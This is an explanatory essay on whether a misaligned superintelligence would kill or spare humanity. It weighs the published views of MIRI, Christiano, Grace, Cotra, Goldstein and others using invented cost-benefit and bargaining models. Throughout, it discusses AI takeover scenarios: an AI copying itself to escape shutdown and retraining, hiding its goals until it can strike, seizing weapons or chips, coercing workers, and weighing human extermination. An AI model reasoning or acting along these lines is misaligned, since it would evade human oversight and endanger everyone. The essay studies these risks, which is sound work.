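Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?* responds to several reasons people give for expecting an AI to leave them alone. One is that it would have no reason to bother with us. Soares replies with a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on the 2025 book, that an AI that neither hates nor loves you can still find another use for your atoms. He adds that living things contain a lot of energy. He recalls that burning the living things on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years.

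Soares's other reasons are that an AI might take the sun's energy as well, and that people might build a rival superintelligence. The AI could guard against a rival by watching people instead of killing them, but he thinks taking them apart would be easier than watching them well enough.

Other objectors point out that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares says this is because we can't yet rearrange a cow's matter into something more useful to us. He adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Some horses survived because people like them. He agrees that an AI that liked having humans around in the same way would not kill us, but thinks giving an AI even a little of this concern is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

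The essay therefore supports a conditional claim, that an AI would kill people if it were completely indifferent to them. Soares says as much in the comments and leaves the case for expecting indifference to his other writing. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who guessed in a comment that killing people would gain an AI at most a billionth more resources, disputes that an AI would be completely indifferent. He argues that with so little to gain, even a slight preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its wealth (about $100 a year, by his estimate) on things it barely cares about.

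Christiano thinks an AI could kill people out of pure indifference, but he finds other routes more likely. AI systems at war with each other might need to develop quickly or seize what people have. A relatively weak AI might have no way to make people harmless except by killing them. Or an AI might want something people couldn't survive, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. Soares doubts that there would be long wars over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. Christiano's list matters for the spider comparison because only the weak AI would kill people as a threat, and it is weaker than the superintelligence most people picture.

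### The case since 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025 and made this argument famous. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already published its case, *The Problem*, on its website that February. *The Problem* keeps the main structure of Omohundro's argument but gives newer reasons for several steps.

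For step 1, MIRI relies less on theorems about consistency than on what companies want to sell. Customers want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, which requires it to keep working towards a result whatever goes wrong. MIRI considers this essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is Stockfish, a leading chess program, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. This shows that a machine can be relentless without emotions, but not that a machine relentless about one project will have a goal beyond it. For example, a builder who overcomes every difficulty to finish a bridge normally stops when the bridge is finished.

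For step 2, MIRI argues that developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't choose what the systems end up pursuing. It compares training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served evolution's purpose until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar substitutes for the goals developers intend, which will stop serving those goals once the AI is powerful enough to find its own equivalent of junk food.

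The reasons given for harm have changed little. MIRI says that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. It also describes being shut down as an obstacle, although anyone who can shut the AI down is really a threat. For step 5, it asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, completing about two hundred years of thinking a week. It concedes that waiting for experiments would slow them down.

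MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. That figure requires near-certainty about every step. A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and says the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. These doubts concern steps 2 and 5 more than the AI's motive.

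### Side effects and deliberate killing

An AI could kill everyone even if it gained nothing from their deaths. MIRI describes an AI whose machines build more machines until, within a few months, their waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI thinks this could happen even if the AI were too powerful to regard people as a threat. The AI would presumably foresee the deaths, but they would be a side effect in the sense that its plan would work equally well if everyone survived.

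An AI that bears no malice could harm people as a side effect of its work or because it sees them as a threat. The difference would show if everyone moved into deep shelters and no longer needed anything the AI wanted. An AI that had only wanted to cover the surface with machines would have no reason to follow them, but one that worried about people building a rival would have a reason to dig, because its plan would fail if they survived. This second AI is like a parent who kills a spider to protect a child. MIRI's own comparison is with the crabgrass on a building site, which dies because nobody takes any notice of it.

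How much an AI would have to care about people to spare them depends on whether it would harm them as a side effect or because they were a threat. An AI that endangered people only through side effects could spare them by leaving the Earth habitable, and Christiano guesses that this would slow it down by something closer to a month than a year. Even slight concern might outweigh that delay. If people were a serious threat, the AI would have to accept a risk to its goal to spare them, and slight concern might not be enough. But an AI far more capable than people could probably protect itself with little effort, and then slight concern might be enough.

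### From useful power to stolen power

Neither kind of harm follows from instrumental convergence alone. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) describes Bostrom's worry that an AI would stumble upon "good tricks" for reaching its goal that are not benign. Researchers have since tried to prove mathematically that such tricks are good for reaching the goal, which is step 3. Step 4, that an AI would use them against people, needs a separate argument.

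Almost everyone finds money useful, and other people have most of it. Yet most people earn money instead of stealing it, because thieves risk prison, working for others pays, and people care about more than money. Critics dispute the step from finding resources useful to taking them from others more than any other step in the argument, since some or all of these reasons might also restrain an AI. Omohundro and Bostrom accept that they can. But prison deters only thieves whom the police can catch, and work pays only while someone needs the worker, so a superintelligence could become powerful enough that neither reason restrains it. Of the three reasons, only caring about something besides the goal would not weaken as the AI became more powerful.

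## Could humans be a threat to something far more capable?

A spider can hurt a person only by biting. People could act against a misaligned AI in at least five ways, though most of these would stop working once the AI was capable enough.

| What people could do | How it would harm the AI's goal | What would protect the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | The AI could do no more work towards the goal | Copies on computers that people can't find or reach |
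| Retrain it | The AI would work towards a different goal | A copy that its developers can't alter |
| Cut off its electricity, chips or spare parts | The AI would slow down and eventually stop | Power stations, factories and repair robots of its own |
| Fight it | People could destroy its computers and power supply | Better weapons and defences, or control of people's weapons |
| Build a second AI with other goals | The AI would have an opponent that might match it | Control of chips and data centres, or a lead too long to close |

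The usual example of a threat humans could pose is the off switch, which the campaign group PauseAI also cites in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in The Spectator that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, so people would have no single machine to unplug. The copies would need powerful computers to run on, and for now people control those. Even so, people might hesitate to switch them off. MIRI expects a shutdown to become more expensive as the world economy becomes more entangled with AI. It wants governments to prepare an "off switch" by tracking the hardware and confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites.

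Retraining could hinder the AI's original goal as much as a shutdown, or more if the new goal conflicted with it. MIRI compares current training methods to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to behave because you have a whip, and a slightly smarter tiger would realise that the whip stops being a problem if you die.

An AI could escape shutdown, retraining and a blockade by getting computers, power stations and factories that people don't control. Weapons are harder to escape. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people's ability to launch nuclear weapons is one reason an AI might want them out of the way. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would beat humanity as decisively as a modern army would beat an 11th-century one. Unlike an 11th-century army, though, people today could destroy a city within hours, so they could do a great deal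 of damage even in a war they had no hope of winning. They would be much less dangerous to an AI that had taken over the launch systems or spread its computers widely enough.

### A second superintelligence

People who defend the argument rely most on the threat of a rival AI, which MIRI says humans could build "if nothing else". Soares grants in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity alone might not stand a chance. But the argument doesn't require people to be powerful themselves. They would only have to build something powerful, and they would have just shown that they could. A spider that could build a tiger would be a similar threat, however small the spider was.

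The rival might come too late, however. The first AI would presumably be better than people at building AI, and it would keep improving while they worked. Suppose it doubled its computing power every six months and people needed two years to build a rival. By the time they switched the rival on, the first AI would have sixteen times its original computing power. A rival that far behind might still do harm, as a small country with a few nuclear weapons can, or the first AI might contain it easily.

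The argument also works best if one AI is far ahead of all the others. If several companies built superintelligences within a few months of each other, an AI that killed everyone would still have to deal with its existing rivals. Its most dangerous rival might even be a successor it built itself, if it couldn't make sure that the successor kept its goal. So the threat of a rival gives an AI most reason to act against people when it has a clear lead but people still have the chips and laboratories to build another AI that could catch up.

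### More capable than a person, or than everyone?

The usual definition of superintelligence compares an AI with the best individual humans, but the AI would have to deal with humanity as a whole. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that people owe most of their power to sharing discoveries and working together. In its example, a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American of this century can have drinks brought from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore not be a match for all of humanity.

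People would also have AI tools. Grace gives the example of an AI that makes pictures, which would have been much faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people's tools keep improving, the capability gap may grow more slowly than the AI's abilities, and people could remain dangerous to it for longer.

Grace is considering AI that is only moderately better than people, and she expects such systems to absorb information and coordinate at least as well as we do. Holden Karnofsky argues in his blog Cold Takes that even AIs no smarter than humans could defeat all of us if they came to rival humanity in population and resources. A superintelligence running millions of copies of itself would have a population the size of a country's.

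A superintelligent AI would have to obtain computers to run copies of itself. Grace points out that an AI's earnings would probably go to its owners, and that greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring control. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but have not defeated them. People could therefore be a serious threat to an AI that was much more intelligent than they were but had few computers and no money.

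### When does removing a threat pay?

An AI might leave a real threat alone because removing it would cost too much, or remove a tiny one because doing so cost almost nothing. A simple rule takes account of both. Removing a threat pays when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the threat does harm, L is how much the AI would lose if it did, and c is the cost of removal. L and c have to be in the same units, such as theorems for an AI that wants to prove theorems. The rule is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and the numbers below are invented to illustrate it. They are not estimates of what a real AI would face. L is 1,000 throughout.

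| Chance of harm (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cost of removal (c) | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Yes |

Suppose the top row describes an AI with a moderate lead over people, and the other two rows describe possible outcomes once its lead has grown. In both, people have become a hundred times less likely to harm it. If removing them has become only five times easier, the AI is better off leaving them alone. If removing them has become five hundred times easier, it is better off removing them, even though they are now almost harmless. The two choices are equally good when removal is fifty times easier.

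As the capability gap widens, humans become less dangerous, which is a reason to ignore them, but also easier to remove, which is a reason not to. The spider comparison obscures this because a spider is both nearly harmless and very easy to kill. People who say a superintelligence wouldn't bother with us are thinking about how dangerous we are (p), while people who say we couldn't stop it are thinking about how hard we would be to remove (c). They could both be right about the size of the gap and still disagree about what the AI would do. To settle that, they would need to know whether p or c falls faster, which they can't learn from the spider comparison.

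The size of the possible loss, L, also matters. An AI with plans for the whole galaxy has more to lose than one whose goal is to prove theorems for a century. If L were a million, a 0.00001 chance of harm would mean an expected loss of 10, so removing humanity would be worthwhile for the AI even if doing so meant a loss of 0.1. But becoming more capable could also make L smaller, because an AI with copies in many places would lose little if people destroyed one of them.

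The expected loss from removing people has to include the risk that the attempt fails. In the top row, the AI's expected loss from leaving people alone is 1. Suppose an attack had a 1% chance of failing, and people would respond to a failed attack by destroying everything the AI cared about. The expected loss from attacking would then be 10, so the AI would be much safer doing nothing. An AI that wanted to remove a small threat would have to be almost certain of success. The rule also leaves out options that might involve a smaller loss than killing people, such as disarming them or making a deal with them.

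### Before the AI is secure

People would be most dangerous to an AI that had goals they would object to but still ran on their machines. Christiano thought a relatively weak AI in this position might have to kill people. MIRI's tiger is a better comparison for this stage than the spider, because a tiger and its trainer can each kill the other.

The AI might hide its goals. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. People who suspected nothing would be unlikely to switch it off, so hiding would make them less of a threat without harming anyone. That would keep the peace for a while, but people would learn of the danger only when they could no longer do much about it. The Spectator's writer points out, however, that an AI that had to trick, bribe, frighten or seduce people would still be vulnerable to them.

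A superintelligent AI would also still need humans. Data centres and power grids depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews, construction workers and heating and cooling technicians, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Making new hardware takes many more people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, writes that AIs that wanted to keep copying themselves would eventually have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them. She calls a population of AIs *self-sufficient* if it could keep doing all this even if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would bring about their own end too.

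If the AI can't achieve any of its goal without people, it loses at least L by killing everyone. Since p can't be more than 1, p × L can't be more than L, so under the rule, killing everyone never leaves the AI better off. An AI that understood that it depended completely on people would therefore have no reason to exterminate them, even if they were certain to switch it off.

The AI might not depend on people completely, though. Chips can work for years, so it wouldn't need a chip factory on the first day, and stocks of fuel would last much longer if nobody else was using electricity. An AI with some robots might therefore gamble on building the rest of what it needed in time. Suppose it had a 20% chance of failing and losing everything. With L at 1,000, that risk alone would mean an expected loss of 200, so the gamble would make sense only if people otherwise had a more than 20% chance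 of stopping it. An AI that expected people to shut it down next month might take that risk, though a secure one never would. This is the best reason to think that the period before an AI is secure would be the most dangerous, even though the AI would still need people then.

An AI could also take control without killing anyone it needed. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while still relying on people for key physical work, and might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people. So an AI's dependence on people protects them much better from extinction than from losing control.

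### How soon could AI do without people?

The usual reply is that AI will need people only until machines can do their work. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would just slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. Its example is chess, which an AI plays better alone than with a human partner. But chess takes no physical skill, and playing it perfectly doesn't enable an AI to repair its own cooling system.

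In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds for an industry. It reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce anything at all without people, *parity* when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when it would produce more with the people gone. Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, but they would stand idle without people to operate them. Cotra says the same is true of every major sector of the economy. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within about five years, with the production of chips, power and robots following later.

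In *The Industrial Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought also expects physical industry to lag behind progress in AI. It describes three stages, in which AI directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally uses nanotechnology, or microscopic machines. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster imagines a concrete version in which car factories are converted to make robots, possibly with a stage in between where superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

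If industry does lag behind, AI could be far more intelligent than people for several years and still depend on them. People would be safer from extermination during those years than the gap in intelligence suggests. Faster automation would shorten this period, and Forethought warns that it could let an AI overthrow humanity sooner.

Estimates of how long AI will depend on humans vary widely. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars, debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* in 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her newsletter she said it might come within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

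Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra says manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though these aren't very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. He also remembers visiting a company six years earlier whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

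Scale is another difficulty. Lee imagines 100 million to a billion robots replacing people. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would not pass 10 million until the tenth year or 100 million until the fourteenth, even if none ever broke. Cotra's ten years would therefore require faster growth, fewer robots or a different technology, all of which she considers possible. Specialised machines could do much of the work, and a superintelligence might direct laboratory research that led to tiny self-copying machines, which would make humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule that out, but he thinks it could take decades.

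Some of the knowledge an AI would need isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's stronger point may be that it is often cheaper to automate 95 to 99% of a job and pay a person to do what is left than to build a robot that can do everything. Those leftover tasks are scattered across the world, including at individual mines in Chile, so together they require a lot of people.

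Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. That is about 1% of humanity at most. Those workers would also need food, medicine and much else that other people produce, so the true number is probably higher. But depending on some people would give an AI little reason to spare those whose work it didn't need. Cotra thinks AI might eventually need only thousands of people, while Lee expects the number to stay far higher. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep an AI running.

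## Would an AI that saw a threat kill people or do something else?

Kornetzke objects that even if an AI came to see humanity as a threat, it might not need to exterminate anyone. A parent who wants a spider out of the bedroom can kill it with a shoe or carry it out in a glass. An AI that wanted to stop people from harming it would have more options. It could take away their weapons and chip factories, persuade them to leave it alone, make a deal with them, or move its computers somewhere they couldn't reach.

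These options don't all remove the same dangers. If an AI moved to the asteroids, people on Earth couldn't switch it off, but they could still build a rival. Taking away their advanced chips would prevent this, but people would notice and might fight. Persuasion could remove every danger, but only while people stayed persuaded.

People deal with many dangerous animals in mild ways. Bees sting, and people could probably come close to wiping them out, but bees pollinate crops, so farmers have a reason to protect them. Jellyfish sting too, and swimmers mostly keep away from them. If bees could have worried about the future 12,000 years ago, they might have correctly predicted that humans would become immensely powerful, but wrongly assumed that humans would use that power to get rid of bees.

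The bee example shows that a much stronger party can have a selfish reason to look after something that could hurt it. But that reason is pollination, which would no longer protect bees if machines could pollinate crops more cheaply. People in Britain exterminated the wolf, which killed their sheep and did nothing for them that they valued. An AI far more capable than people could more easily cooperate with them, avoid them or kill them, so we can't tell from its ability alone whether it would treat them like bees or like wolves.

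### What would each option cost the AI?

The removal rule in the previous section covered only two options, getting rid of people or leaving them alone. The AI might also be able to contain people, which can change the answer. "Containment" here means any arrangement that leaves people alive but unable to do much harm, such as confiscating their advanced chips and watching for new ones. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that the AI has 1,000 units to lose and that people have a 0.001 chance of destroying all of them if the AI does nothing.

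| Option | Direct cost | Chance of losing everything | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Kill everyone | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.5 |
| Contain people | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |
| Kill everyone, once the AI is stronger | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

Killing everyone would be better than leaving people alone if the AI counted only the direct loss of 0.5. But a 0.002 chance that people retaliate and ruin its plans adds an expected loss of 2, which makes killing the worst of the first three options, while containment is the best.

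The last row describes an AI strong enough to kill everyone with few resources and hardly any risk. Killing would then be better for the AI than containment, if its loss from containment were still 0.4. That loss would probably be smaller, because an AI with machines that could safely kill everyone could use similar machines to guard everyone. Soares expects killing to be easier than guarding. Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks guarding would take very few resources. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every person wouldn't take much compared with keeping the person fed.

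Killing people does have one lasting advantage for the AI. If it contained them instead, it would have to guard them for as long as any were alive, and a guard system that works for a century might fail in the next one. An AI that cared only about its goal might therefore kill people even if containing them took very few resources. But in the table, the stronger AI gains only 0.2 out of 1,000 by killing people instead of containing them, so a very slight preference for keeping them alive would reverse its decision.

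### Why fight if both sides lose by it?

The table treats people as a risk for the AI to manage, but people would make decisions too. Political scientists have a standard model of how two sides in a conflict choose between war and a deal. It starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since war destroys things that both sides want and some deal should always suit both better. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to lie about them. The second is that each side may be unable to make promises that the other can trust.

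The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this model to a conflict between people and AIs that have roughly human levels of power. Let the two sides be A and B, and let the resources they are fighting over be worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources. The expected value of war is then

for A: *p* × (1 − *d*)

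for B: (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)

The values of war to the two sides add up to 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of resources that war destroys. This is less than 1, so some peaceful split always leaves both sides better off. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, war is worth 0.4 to each, and both do better under any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. A deal exists even when one side is much weaker. If A has a 95% chance of winning, war is worth 0.76 to A and 0.04 to B, so both would prefer a split that gave A 0.85 and B 0.15.

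A peaceful split works only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win a war. Suppose people and an AI each thought they had a 70% chance. Each would expect 0.56 from a war and refuse anything less, but those two shares add up to more than 1, so no split could satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks people and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and they might fight largely over computer networks, where generals have little experience. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be obedient. People who were certain of winning would see no reason to offer an AI anything. He recommends developing better ways to measure what AIs can do, particularly in war.

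### A promise the AI could not keep

Two sides that agreed exactly on their chances of winning could still go to war if those chances were about to change. Suppose people and an AI divide one unit of resources each year for four years. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.05 units once from the war. People would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war this year, but by next year the AI will have improved so much that their chance will fall to 0.05 and stay there.

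If people fight now, they can expect

0.4 × 4 − 0.05 = 1.55

If they keep the peace, the most they can get this year is the whole unit. Next year three units will remain, and the AI could expect

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 = 2.80

from a war over them. It has no reason to accept less than that in a deal, so people can get at most 0.20 over the last three years. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.20 to them, and they would do better to fight now.

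Both sides would be better off with a deal than with this war. Suppose the AI offered people all of this year's unit and a fifth of each later one. People would get 1.6 instead of 1.55, and the AI would get 2.4 instead of the 2.35 it could expect from a war this year. But next year, the AI would get 2.4 by keeping its promise, when it could expect 2.80 by fighting. People can work this out in advance, so they won't believe the promise even if the AI makes it sincerely. *Freeing Thucydides*, another online essay, describes the same problem between countries, where once one of them has disarmed, its neighbours can break their promises whenever they like.

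In this example, people are the ones who attack. The AI would rather wait, because its position improves with time. But Goldstein notes that a growing power may see the attack coming and strike first. An AI might therefore kill people it would have been content to share with, because it couldn't convince them that it would go on sharing. Nothing like this happens between a parent and a spider, because the spider doesn't know that the parent is coming back to kill it.

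How far people's chance of winning falls matters a great deal. If it fell only to 0.2, the AI could expect 2.35 from a war next year instead of 2.80. It would have to leave people up to 0.65, so peace could be worth 1.65 to them, more than they could expect from fighting. This is why Goldstein wants to limit how fast AI improves. He cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war while power shifts gradually. Goldstein is more worried about sudden jumps in ability and about AIs that improve AI.

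Compromise is hard when the deal itself would change which side is stronger and so decide who wins the next dispute. An AI that agreed to an off switch would become weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself would soon face a stronger one. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage.

A war might still stop short of killing everyone. Human enemies often limit their wars without negotiating, by stopping at lines that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side holds back partly because it has the same things to lose. Goldstein fears that these limits would fail with AIs, which may have no cities or civilians of their own. Many data centres are in or near human cities, so an attack on an AI could kill a lot of people. One of his suggestions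 is to give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect, but this would also give AIs somewhere to build factories that people don't control.

### Would legal rights for AI keep the peace?

If the problem is that neither side can trust the other, the law might help, since it lets strangers trust each other in business. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property, and sue people who wrong them. They propose this to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on AIs being conscious.

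Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather have an AI whose goals overlap by 80%, so it has a strong reason to switch off or reprogram the one it has. The AI has a reason to resist. The company and the government can predict this, which gives them a reason to act quickly and forcefully, and the AI can predict that too. Salib and Goldstein call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

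They think trade could change this. The payoffs below are invented to show how.

| What happens | Without trade | With trade worth 2 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one side attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both sides attack | 1 each | 1 each |

A side that expects peace gets 4 by attacking. Staying peaceful gets it 3 without trade and 5 with trade, so with trade, two sides that expect peace from each other have no reason to attack. Peace still isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking than by staying peaceful and getting 0.

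A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein instead have in mind ordinary trades, such as people providing computing power and an AI providing a cure for a cancer in return. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and over many years the deals would be worth far more than a victory.

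They also explain why two simpler laws would fail. A law that threatened AIs with punishment would hardly deter an AI that already expected people to switch it off. Nobody could guarantee that people would honour a right not to be switched off as AIs became more powerful. Such a right would also benefit AIs only by making people worse off, whereas both sides gain from a trade.

Trade would help in the four-year example too. Suppose war at any time would reduce each side's payoff by another 0.2 through lost trade. Fighting now would then be worth 1.35 to people, while peace would be worth up to 1.40, so they would have a reason to keep the peace even though their chances would still fall to 0.05.

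Salib and Goldstein give computing power as an example of a payment, but an AI would need computing power to run more copies of itself. Paying AIs in it could therefore bring about the shift in power that makes people want to fight. People could pay in something less dangerous, but an AI that owned property could presumably sell what it received and buy computing power. AI companies would also object, since an AI with the right to work for anyone would be worth much less to the company that paid to build it.

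The proposal also depends on courts being able to hold an AI to a contract. Courts rely on police, banks and, in the end, soldiers, and an AI that could defeat all of them would obey a court only when it wanted to. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea", and Goldstein says in his paper on war that such models don't apply to AIs dramatically stronger than people, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. When one side is strong enough, it loses almost nothing by going to war. AI rights might therefore help people through the years when humans and AIs can seriously hurt each other, which may be the most dangerous years. But these rights can't secure peace with a superintelligence that no longer needs anything from us.

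### How long would people have something to trade?

Grace (2023) argues that we don't trade with ants because we have no way of telling them what we want or what we would pay. She thinks people miss this when they give the common reply "we don't trade with ants" to anyone who hopes to trade with a superintelligence. Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for and can't get by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or moving out of the kitchen. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria.

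An AI could talk to us, so the communication barrier that stops us from bargaining with ants wouldn't exist. Very simple bargains would be possible even if people couldn't follow most of the AI's thinking. Grace gives the example of telling ants that we won't kill them if they move elsewhere, which would benefit both sides. But she concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas at some point there may be nothing people can do that AIs can't.

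Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still find work, because of the economic principle of *comparative advantage*. Yudkowsky explains the principle in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does, and its lead is greatest in buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45, so even the country that is faster at making both gains from trade.

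Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage but doesn't think it would save anyone. The principle is that two countries do better by trading than by not trading, assuming both go on existing. It doesn't show that trading with a country is better than seizing its land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many no longer earned enough to pay for their hay. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but they often took their land instead because it was worth more to them than the trade.

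Soares also applies his point about cows to trade. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can build a better trading partner out of their atoms.

So trade would protect people only while an AI gained more by trading with them than by using their land and energy itself, or while it would lose too much by taking these by force. Salib and Goldstein may be right that this protection would last longer than most people expect. One reason, given in the previous section, is that robots may take decades to replace the last human workers. But the protection would weaken as the AI became stronger.

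Unlike ants, people who were a threat could also offer the AI their own restraint. They could promise not to build a rival AI, and let inspectors into their chip factories to show they were keeping that promise. In the first table, the AI loses 0.4 by containing people, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 for an agreement that worked equally well. Here too, though, people would have to trust the AI to keep its side of the agreement after they had given up the ability to hurt it.

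### Would a little kindness be enough?

An AI that neither feared nor needed people might still spare them if it cared about them slightly. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees with Christiano that the AI would give up very little by doing so. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and that it would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach in space.

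In his essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky answers a different argument, that a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is $77, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, unless he also wants to.

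Christiano and Greenblatt could accept all of this, because they object to the claim that an AI would have no concern for people at all. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, because the process that forms them is messy, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that none of those preferences would favour the civilisation that made the AI.

Soares thinks it would be very hard to give an AI even slight concern for people, and he doubts that any such concern would be for people as they are. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but it might then build an improved version to suit its own taste. He compares this to people who set out to preserve the environment and then, out of what they consider kindness, change it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that did the same to people might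 end up looking after something that only resembles humanity.

So the two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to have slight concern and what that concern would be for, and they can't settle this by working out how few resources it would take to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. His reasons include kindness, but also others, such as that the AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing people. A reader who shares many of his intuitions replied that the chance was no more than 10 to 15%, and that most of this came from the possibility of aliens.

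Even a real motive might not be enough. Greenblatt describes three ways in which it could fail:

- The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed expensive.
- Several AIs might be racing each other, so that any of them that slowed down for people's sake would lose a large share of the resources.
- The AI might never get round to it, just as people and organisations constantly neglect tiny priorities that would cost them almost nothing.

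He gives about a 20% chance that something like this would defeat a small motive. Overall, he guesses that industrial expansion would wipe out humanity in about 15% of takeovers.

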